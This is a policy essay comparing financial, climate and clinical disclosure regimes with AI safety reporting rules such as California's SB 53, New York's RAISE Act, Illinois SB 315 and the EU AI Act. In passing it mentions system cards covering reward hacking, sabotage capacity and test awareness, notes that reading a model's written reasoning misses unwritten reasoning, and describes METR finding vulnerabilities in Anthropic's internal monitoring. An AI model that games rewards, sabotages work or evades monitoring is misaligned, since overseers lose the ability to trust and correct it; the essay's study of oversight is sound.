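# Financial, climate and clinical trial disclosure rules as models for AI safety reporting

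## What AI safety reports are and what a disclosure regime consists of

A frontier AI safety report describes what dangerous things a highly capable, general-purpose AI model can do, how its developer tested for them, which safeguards the developer applied and how much risk the developer thinks remains. Developers usually publish one, called a "system card" or "model card", with each major model. They published these reports voluntarily at first. California has required them since January 2026, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes related duties under its AI Act.

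Other fields have required organisations to report on themselves for much longer. Listed companies publish accounts, many large firms publish figures on their greenhouse gas emissions, and drug companies enter the design of a clinical trial in a public register before the trial starts. Each practice rests on a disclosure regime, meaning the rules, bodies and sanctions that determine what an organisation must report, in what form, to whom, and what happens if the report is false or missing. All three regimes have gone wrong at times, often in ways researchers have measured, so designers of AI reporting rules have plenty of experience to draw on.

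### Inside a system card

The system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, is hard to understand without the company's safety framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a standing policy that ties levels of capability, called thresholds, to safeguards. For example, a threshold might be that a model gives real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability before release. If the model reaches the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule out that it does, the developer has to put certain protections in place, such as filters that block some requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves). The developer then judges the remaining risk. A system card describes how the developer carried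 out this process for one model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, assesses the model's overall risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low "alignment risk", roughly the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits of this kind, so the earlier verdict more or less carries over. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the grade as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a more powerful Anthropic model. Anthropic ranked Opus 5's hacking ability above that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and below that of another model, Mythos 5, and kept safeguards on cyber requests.

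The final judgement is given in words. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 also gave a grade of "very low", though a higher one than for previous Sonnet models. Readers have to trust that "very low" means the same thing in both documents.

Cards also cover much more than weapons and hacking. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported on honesty, user wellbeing, reward hacking (when a model gets credit for a task without really doing it), the model's capacity for sabotage, whether it notices that it is being tested, and the model's own welfare.

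### Who must publish what

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The legislature then wrote a much narrower law, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* lists its effective date as 1 January 2026.

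The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish two documents, one of which is the safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, the protections tied to them, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, its response to serious incidents and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

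The other document is a "transparency report", due before or when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, including the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk (which the law defines by deaths and property damage), the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

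The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

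New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The report required under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* must contain the same items as California's. Unlike California's law, the act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office, naming the company, its main owners and its contact persons. Large developers pay the office's costs. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, which gives it a plausible legal basis for prescribing a common format for safety reports.

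Illinois followed with SB 315, which Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, dates to 6 July 2026. Most of it applies from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and to undergo a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", which may matter a lot. The clause on reports has no start date of its own. It probably takes effect in January 2027, although the reports must summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028.

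*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three statutes amount to a de facto national standard because developers will operate in these states and nationwide. That seems right for the contents of the report, but deadlines differ more. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

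The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies it. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a framework and sends a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, before it puts the model on the market. The report must explain the developer's analysis of the risks, its protections and its reasons for going ahead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes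 the Code's requirement that the report also describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in building and checking other models. The regulator sees much more than the public does, because signatories publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

| Law | Applies from | Public documents | Sent to an authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
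| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework; report with each new model | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework; report with each new model | Internal-use summary; disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Framework; report with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Internal-use summary; disclosure statement every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
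| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Framework and model report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Where current reports fall short

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics advising the state, found "systemic opacity in key areas" in the AI industry and named safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which outsiders lack information. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature accepted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but judged that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

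Some reports came late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Early users could not consult either card before deciding whether to use the model. Both cases predate the American laws, which now set the deadline at release.

Omissions from the reports are harder to fix. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for AI research, sometimes well before release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company triggers no public report, only the confidential summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use, and that no standard procedure for reporting on it exists. They propose that developers disclose,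 for example, how long their internal models typically run without human steering, or what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

Comparison across developers is weaker still. The preamble to SB 53 calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law makes reporting mandatory and does very little to standardize it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Each developer picks its own thresholds and tests. Even a single developer's figures can change after publication. In a later copy of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic noted that it had re-run some test problems with leaked answers removed, and that 8 of 11 answers were still correct. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but anyone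 who had already copied the old score into a comparison would not know to change it. The problem is international. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on evaluation and verification than on institutions. The first remedy they list is coordinated testing that yields comparable evidence that others can review.

Critics also question whether the verdicts deserve the confidence with which developers state them. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card as thorough and honest about its limits, but finds some verdicts "more confident than the methods warrant". One method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. Another is to have AI models grade the tested model's behaviour. Those graders came largely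 from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In a separate criticism of the Opus 5 card, thezvi argues that danger should be judged by the performance a competent user could get from the model. Opus 5 failed some experiments, in one case after idling for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study, but such a user would have stepped in. These criticisms don't show that either model is unsafe, but they do show that a reader who sees only the card has trouble telling a sound verdict from a generous one.

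### The parts of a disclosure regime

"Should AI companies have to report like listed companies?" is too coarse a question, because a disclosure regime bundles together several devices, and a lawmaker can adopt one without the rest. Seven of them recur across finance, climate and medicine:

- Scope is the rule that decides who has to report.
- Materiality is the test of which facts are important enough that the organisation must disclose them.
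- A standard format fixes the headings, units and methods of a report, so that readers can set two reports side by side.
- Advance registration obliges an organisation to put on record what it will measure, and how, before it knows the results.
- An independent check is an examination of the report by an outsider who can see the evidence behind it.
- Liability is the legal responsibility that an organisation or its officers bear for a false or misleading report.
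- Enforcement is the work of an authority that looks for missing or defective reports and penalises those responsible.

The American AI laws cover only some of these well. Their scope is clear. They prohibit materially misleading statements, with an exception for good faith, and they give enforcement to the state attorney general. Only Illinois provides for an independent check, which begins in 2028. The laws contain almost no format requirements apart from the machine-readable clause.

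Advance registration of tests is also missing. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois register the company and its owners, not the tests it plans to run. A published framework comes closer, since it commits the developer to thresholds in advance. But the developer can change the framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, and it doesn't have to announce which tests it will run on a given model or what score would count as failure.

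### How disclosure changes conduct

Publishing a danger does not reduce it. Something has to happen next, and there are two main accounts of what that is.

In one of them, readers act on what is disclosed and the discloser responds to their choices. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, three scholars of public policy, called this the "action cycle" in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, display hygiene grades in their windows. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere. The owner notices the empty tables, works out why and cleans the kitchen. The next inspection brings a better grade, which the diner then sees. The cycle fails if any step does, for example if the grade is hard to find or understand, the diner has nowhere else to go, or the owner never connects the lost business with the grade. This is why Fung, Graham and Weil emphasize whether information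 fits into decisions that people already make. Bommasani and colleagues hope that disclosure in AI will similarly lead to better informed decisions by consumers, the public and policymakers. A company choosing between two models could act on comparable safety reports, but it is less clear what a person with no dealings with either developer could do.

On the other account, reporting can change what a company does even if few people or none read the report. Somebody inside the company has to run the tests, collect the results and sign the conclusions, which makes gaps harder to ignore. SB 53 adds legal pressure, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit. They also describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates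 AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The prospect of such a test makes staff more careful, which publishing a web page may not. But a company can learn to produce the document without changing anything else, particularly if the same staff write the same paragraphs each time and nobody questions them.

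Financial, climate, medical and AI reports can all be judged by the same four tests. The first is whether the report is complete, covering everything material, including unwelcome results. The second is whether it can be compared with other organisations' reports and with the same organisation's earlier ones. The third is whether it is true, without misleading by omission. The fourth is whether it changes behaviour. This is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the duty to report. Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as comparing organisations just inside a rule's scope with those just outside it, or the same organisations before and after the rule took effect.

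## US accounting standards and machine-readable filings

In the 1920s, readers could not compare one American company's accounts with another's, and AI safety reports have the same weakness today. The New York Stock Exchange had persuaded most of its listed companies to hire auditors for their yearly accounts. But Zeff's *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004* reports that the contents of these accounts varied greatly, and many gave little detail. After the 1929 stock market crash, critics argued that the lack of reliable financial information had helped cause it.

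Congress responded with two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells new shares or bonds to the public to register the offering and describe its business and finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies listed on an exchange to report regularly, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. The SEC could prescribe accounting methods but mostly left that work to accountants. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support", so someone had to establish which methods had that support.

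The accounting profession took a long time to learn to set standards well. A committee of its professional body issued 51 bulletins over two decades and often left companies a choice of methods. The Accounting Principles Board took over in 1959, but its members worked part-time and kept their jobs at accounting firms and companies. In 1962 the board ruled that companies should spread the benefit of a new tax credit over the life of the equipment they had bought. Some large accounting firms refused to follow the ruling, the SEC accepted more than one method, and the board backed down in 1964. In 1973 the profession gave the job to a new, full-time body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which still sets the standards.

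### How FASB makes a rule, and who pays

FASB has seven members, who leave their former employers when they join. The trustees of a separate foundation appoint them. A new rule usually begins with a complaint from investors, companies or auditors that the existing rules handle some transaction badly. FASB's staff study the problem, and the board decides whether to take it on. The members then discuss it in public meetings and publish a draft. Anyone can send comments, and the board sometimes holds round tables. The members review the draft in public, often change it, and can adopt it by a simple majority vote. The final text amends a single body of rules called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. The process can take years.

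FASB is a private body, so its rules bind companies only because the SEC recognises them. The SEC (2003) explained the terms of recognition in a policy statement that applied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Most of the standard setter's trustees must have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years. The standard setter must also keep its rules current and be able to change them promptly by majority vote. The SEC recognises FASB as a whole and doesn't have to approve each rule, but it can still refer problems to FASB, comment on appointments and write accounting rules itself. The SEC said it had rarely refused to accept a FASB standard. It did so in 1978, when it declined to require oil and gas companies to use FASB's method.

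Before 2002, FASB depended partly on donations from the accounting firms and companies that had to follow its rules. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company that dislikes a new rule can no longer stop paying. Larger companies pay more because the fee is based on stock market value. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) notes that the law makes FASB's whole budget payable from this fee.

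The SEC reviews FASB's fee each year, however, which gives it some leverage. CFO Dive reported that the SEC approved the 2026 fee about two months after cutting the equivalent fee for the PCAOB, the auditors' regulator, by 18.4%. Some observers read that cut as an attempt to limit the PCAOB's enforcement work.

### Stock options and fair value

Stock options were the hardest test of FASB's independence in the 1990s. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today, so if the share price rises, the employee gains at the expense of the other shareholders. Companies that paid staff in options usually recorded no cost. In 1993 FASB proposed that they estimate the value of the options and deduct it from profit.

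Technology companies protested that deducting the cost of employee stock options would wipe out their reported earnings and make it harder for start-ups to hire. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every FASB rule. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged FASB to back down, which he later called his biggest mistake as chairman. FASB's final rule of 1995 encouraged companies to deduct the cost but allowed them to disclose it in a footnote, and nearly all of them chose the footnote. FASB made the deduction compulsory only in 2004, after the accounting scandals had changed the politics. Even then the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict the rule, but the Senate did not pass it.

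FASB already had its levy when its next major dispute arose, over rules requiring banks to report many securities at "fair value", roughly the price they would fetch in a sale today. When markets froze in 2008, banks complained that the few remaining sales were fire sales that made sound assets look almost worthless. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules quickly or Congress would do it for him. FASB published proposals within a week, allowed about two weeks for comments and voted on 2 April. The changes gave banks more room to rely on their own models when a market was inactive. They also let banks keep part of the loss on some debt securities out of reported profit, which two of the board's five members opposed.

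There was a serious argument for some relief, since prices in a panic can be a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay. But three weeks was too short to settle that question, and FASB is unlikely to have chosen that timetable itself. The levy had removed one way of putting pressure on the board, but companies could still go to Congress. American lobbying over accounting rules has been extensive enough since 1990 that *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) gives it its own section.

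### Did mandatory disclosure help investors?

For decades economists doubted that the securities laws had helped investors much. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), George Stigler compared new share issues from 1923 to 1928, before the laws, with issues from 1949 to 1955, tracking each share's price relative to the market for up to five years. In both periods, buyers did roughly a fifth worse than the market in the first year. Stigler concluded that the SEC's rules had made little difference. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that his own figures favoured the later period after the first year. Returns on new issues also varied less after the laws, though Stigler thought this might only mean that the SEC had kept risky young companies out of the market. So much else changed between the 1920s and the 1950s that any difference or similarity between the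 two periods is weak evidence of the laws' effect.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) made a closer comparison. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act. The other 38% did not, so the Act should have affected them more. Benston found no meaningful difference between the groups in how returns or risk changed around the time of the Act, and concluded that the disclosure rules had no measurable benefit. Friend and Randolph Westerfield objected that sales were a poor dividing line, since nearly all the companies already published their profits. The Act's fraud penalties also applied to both groups, so comparing them would not reveal any benefit they shared.

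The best evidence of the three comes from 1964, when Congress extended the regular reporting duties to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Until then, the duties had mostly covered companies listed on exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares the companies that had to change most with similar listed companies that the law didn't affect. Shares in the first group gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more from the time the law was first proposed until it took effect. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

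These effects are large, but the larger estimate covers a long period in which other factors could have moved over-the-counter share prices. The smaller estimate is harder to attribute to such factors because companies began to comply at different times. The main doubt is whether all the gains were new wealth. Some may have come from insiders, who could no longer exploit outside shareholders so easily. If so, the law transferred wealth as well as creating it, and that transfer was much of its value to outside shareholders.

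The studies suggest that mandatory disclosure helps most where companies previously disclosed little. Benston's companies were already fairly open, unlike many in the 1964 study. The leading AI developers already publish long system cards, so a law that only requires them to continue may change little compared with one that covers what they now leave out.

### What a tag is

Shared rules made it possible to compare accounts, but for most of the twentieth century an analyst still had to copy the figures out by hand. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) labels the figures so that software can read them. A company that reports revenue of $4.2 billion for 2025 tags the number with the concept ("revenue"), the company, the period, the unit and the precision. The concept comes from a shared dictionary called a taxonomy. FASB maintains the taxonomy for American accounts, and the SEC accepts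 updated versions of it. A program can then collect the revenue of thousands of companies, even if they use different names for it.

The SEC adopted its XBRL mandate in January 2009. About 500 of the largest companies started filing in XBRL that summer, and the rest followed by 2011. In *Does It Add Up?* (2010), Roger Debreceny and colleagues checked the arithmetic in the first round of filings and found errors in about a quarter of them. Typically a company had entered a negative number as a positive one or set up its totals wrongly. In *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?* (2013), Hui Du, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Xiaochuan Zheng counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings, but found that companies made fewer as they gained experience.

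Custom tags are a more persistent problem. A company may create its own tag if the taxonomy has no suitable concept, but other companies' filings will contain no match for it. Some custom tags are necessary because businesses differ. But *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) found that about 40% of the custom tags in its sample duplicated a concept already in the taxonomy. SEC staff reported in 2014 that the largest companies had steadily reduced their use of custom tags and that smaller companies had not.

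The evidence on the benefits of tagging is mixed. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014) found that in the first year, the gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold tagging companies' shares widened around filing dates, a sign that dealers feared trading with someone better informed. They had expected tagging to put small investors on a more equal footing with large ones, but large investors may have had the software first. Joung Kim, Jee-Hae Lim and Won Gyun No (2012) studied the same early adopters and found that their share prices were less volatile after they filed, which suggests easier access to information. Blankespoor (2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail, so tagging can change what a company reports as well as how easily people can read it.

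### A tagged record for an AI test

A developer could report a dangerous-capability test in the same way. The table shows invented records from two developers that ran the same set of 100 hacking tasks.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A-4, build of 3 March | B-7, build of 20 May |
| Test | Intrusion tasks, version 2.1 | Intrusion tasks, version 2.1 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10; one success is enough |
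| Tools allowed | Command line, no internet | Command line, no internet |
| Score | 31% | 52% |
| 95% interval | 23% to 41% | 42% to 62% |
| Developer's threshold | 50% | 60% |

The records show that B's model had ten tries at each task and A's had one, so B's higher score doesn't establish that its model is the better hacker. A reader who saw only the scores in the two system cards would miss this. If A's model has a 31% chance of solving any task on any try, and the tries are independent, it would solve about 98% of the tasks in ten tries (1 − 0.69¹⁰). If it instead always solves the same 31 tasks and never solves the others, it would still score 31%. A's score with ten tries could lie anywhere between these figures, so nobody can rank the models until A reruns the test with ten tries or B reports how often its first try worked. A standard could require everyone to report both one-try and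 ten-try scores.

The intervals show how far a score could move by chance if the developer drew another 100 tasks of the same kind. B's model scored below its 60% threshold, but the interval extends past 60%, so the test doesn't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A's interval stays below 50%, but A set its threshold for a single try, and a real attacker would try more than once. A reader can find all this in seven lines, whereas in current system cards the same facts may be spread over many pages or missing.

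The comparison works only because both developers used the same version of the same test. If each had written its own, the records would be like two custom tags, impossible to compare even though they were neatly formatted. The machine-readable clause in the Illinois law has this weakness because it supplies no shared dictionary. AI risk also lacks a common unit like the dollar in accounting, so a taxonomy for AI would have to start with narrower things, such as named tests and the conditions under which developers run them. Even a perfect record could not show whether solving these tasks predicts real attacks.

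### Who would write the standard

Someone has to write a shared dictionary and keep it up to date. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wants AI companies to start from the measurements they already use to run their systems. In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) points out that the accountants of the 1930s standardised what businesses already did. He proposes a common set of operating metrics, which companies would report regularly to regulators and the public, and a process for revising them. In a foreword to the essay, his AI Disclosures Project admits that it struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology and "didn't get very far initially". It turned instead to the logs and dashboards that companies keep for their own use, which auditors could draw on.

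Part of the difficulty is that any fixed list quickly goes out of date. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent and outdated ones pile up and nobody follows them. Their example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that chained together many runs of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. Earlier safety tests had not looked for this ability because people assumed that models which only produce text could not have it. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods, and they want audits to cover how a company develops its models as well as the finished product.

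In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with more power than FASB, which writes rules and leaves the checking to others. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund and that polices them under the SEC's supervision. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the new body would decide which models count as frontier models, write the tests, and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would go further and give a federal agency the power to block a release from the start, according to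 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, which invites the objection that industry would capture the body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, that developers fund shared testing equipment, and that independent institutions do the testing.

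Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* defends a self-regulator on which every member company has a board seat, alongside independent directors. It answers the objection that companies would capture the regulator by arguing that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would bring at least some of this into the open. This is a weak reason to give the companies votes, though the point about lobbying is fair.

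FASB's history suggests that who funds a standard-setter matters less than who can withdraw the funding. Industry pays for FASB, but thousands of companies share the cost and none can refuse to pay. A levy on frontier AI developers would fall on a handful of companies, each of which would notice the cost and could threaten to fight it. Funding from outside the industry would not have helped FASB in 1994 or 2009, when the pressure came through Congress.

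The president can also apply pressure. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. He would rather have an independent board write a standard and auditors check compliance. His model is the international accounting board, whose members became full-time in 2001, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. But FASB has a similar design and still relies on the SEC to recognise its rules and review its fee, so a private board would not be entirely free of presidential influence.

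The federal government has not created any of these bodies. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a self-regulator under the SEC, and The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later reported that a draft order to create one had lost momentum. In September, six companies instead signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards are in place.

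## Whose risks must be disclosed

Shared definitions and tags help only with the facts a company reports. Materiality is the usual test for which facts it must report, and the result depends heavily on whether the test counts harm to the company's investors or harm to everyone else.

### The reasonable investor

American securities law is concerned with harm to investors. The Supreme Court's definition of a material fact comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, wanted TSC's other shareholders to approve selling the company to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, partly because the document sent to shareholders did not say that National's president also chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

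The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976) rejected that standard as too low. An omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would consider it important when deciding how to vote. The fact doesn't have to change their vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and that National had nominated half the directors, so the chairmanship was not obviously important. The Court also feared that a lower standard would lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which is also a risk with long system cards.

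Many important facts concern events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer of heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although a would-be buyer had been meeting its officers since 1976. In December 1978 Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) rejected this argument because investors can understand that a merger may fall through. It applied the TSC definition of materiality to the main rule against securities fraud. For uncertain events, it told courts to weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S.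 224 (1988)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude, although the Court spoke only of balancing them.

A company can't dismiss a danger merely because it has little data. Akin Gump's legal alert *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* describes a case about Zicam, a cold remedy whose maker had withheld reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a ruling that the possible link between Zicam and loss of smell could be material even without a statistically significant correlation. The same reasoning would apply to a worrying result from an AI test that a developer had run only a few times.

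### A small chance of a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion finds a 1 in 100,000 chance that its new model will help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Nobody can estimate such a chance this precisely, but the invented numbers show how Basic's test works.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 billion ÷ 100,000, or $5 million. That is a thousandth of one percent of the company's value, and few investors would care. The public's expected loss is 10 million ÷ 100,000, or 100 deaths. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. On that basis, the public's expected loss is $1.3 billion, or 260 times the shareholders' loss.

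The gap between the public's loss and the shareholders' loss grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the pandemic killed 100 million people, the public's expected loss would rise tenfold, but the shareholders' loss would stay at $5 million because the smaller pandemic would already have wiped them out. An investor with shares in many companies would lose money on the others too, but Basic's test depends on what the event means for the company that issued the shares.

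The finding could still be material if it might lead regulators to delay the model. Suppose it creates a 20% chance of a delay that would cost the company $50 billion. The expected loss is then $10 billion, or 2% of the company's value, which many shareholders would want to know about. The company might therefore have to disclose the finding, but only because of the possible delay.

### Double materiality

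The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, requires companies to report both how environmental and social matters affect their finances (financial materiality) and how their activities affect people and the environment (impact materiality). A company must report a matter that meets either test, an approach called "double materiality".

Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which accompany the directive, a company rates the severity of an impact by how grave the harm is, how widely it spreads and how hard it would be to put right. If the harm hasn't happened yet, the company also rates its likelihood. The company chooses its own scale and cut-off, and many companies score from 1 to 5.

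On such a scale, the pandemic finding would get 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood. Multiplying them gives 5 out of 25, the same as for a trivial nuisance that is certain to happen. The standards partly prevent this by giving severity priority over likelihood where a potential harm affects human rights. Under this rule, a company would probably have to treat the finding as material, despite the small expected loss to its shareholders. However, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the standards' ten topics, which include climate change, workers and consumers, specifically addresses AI.

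The directive originally covered about 50,000 companies, including any that exceeded two of three thresholds: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. Many companies complained about the cost, and in February 2026 the EU adopted a package of cuts known as the Omnibus. The directive now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removes well over 80% of the original group. It still requires double materiality and a light outside check of the reports. The employee threshold would work poorly for AI, because a developer can train a frontier model with fewer than 1,000 staff.

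### Do harms to others come back as costs?

Defenders of the investor test argue that companies don't need to separately report the harm they do to others, because that harm eventually costs them money. Victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. For example, Meta paid $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois and shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the settlement. Once investors expect such costs, the harm is material to them and belongs in the company's filings. Managers and courts also have decades of practice in applying this test.

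Critics reply that a company suffers from the harm it causes only if someone can hold it accountable. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue. If AI-generated disinformation damages public debate, everyone may be slightly worse off, but hardly anyone has a legal claim.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested the two views on past incidents. They collected 9,001 cases from 2016 to September 2026 in which AI caused or contributed to harm, using three public databases that rely largely on news reports. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved. The SEC requires listed companies to describe their material risks in these filings. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the harm, so the researchers could compare the earlier and later filings.

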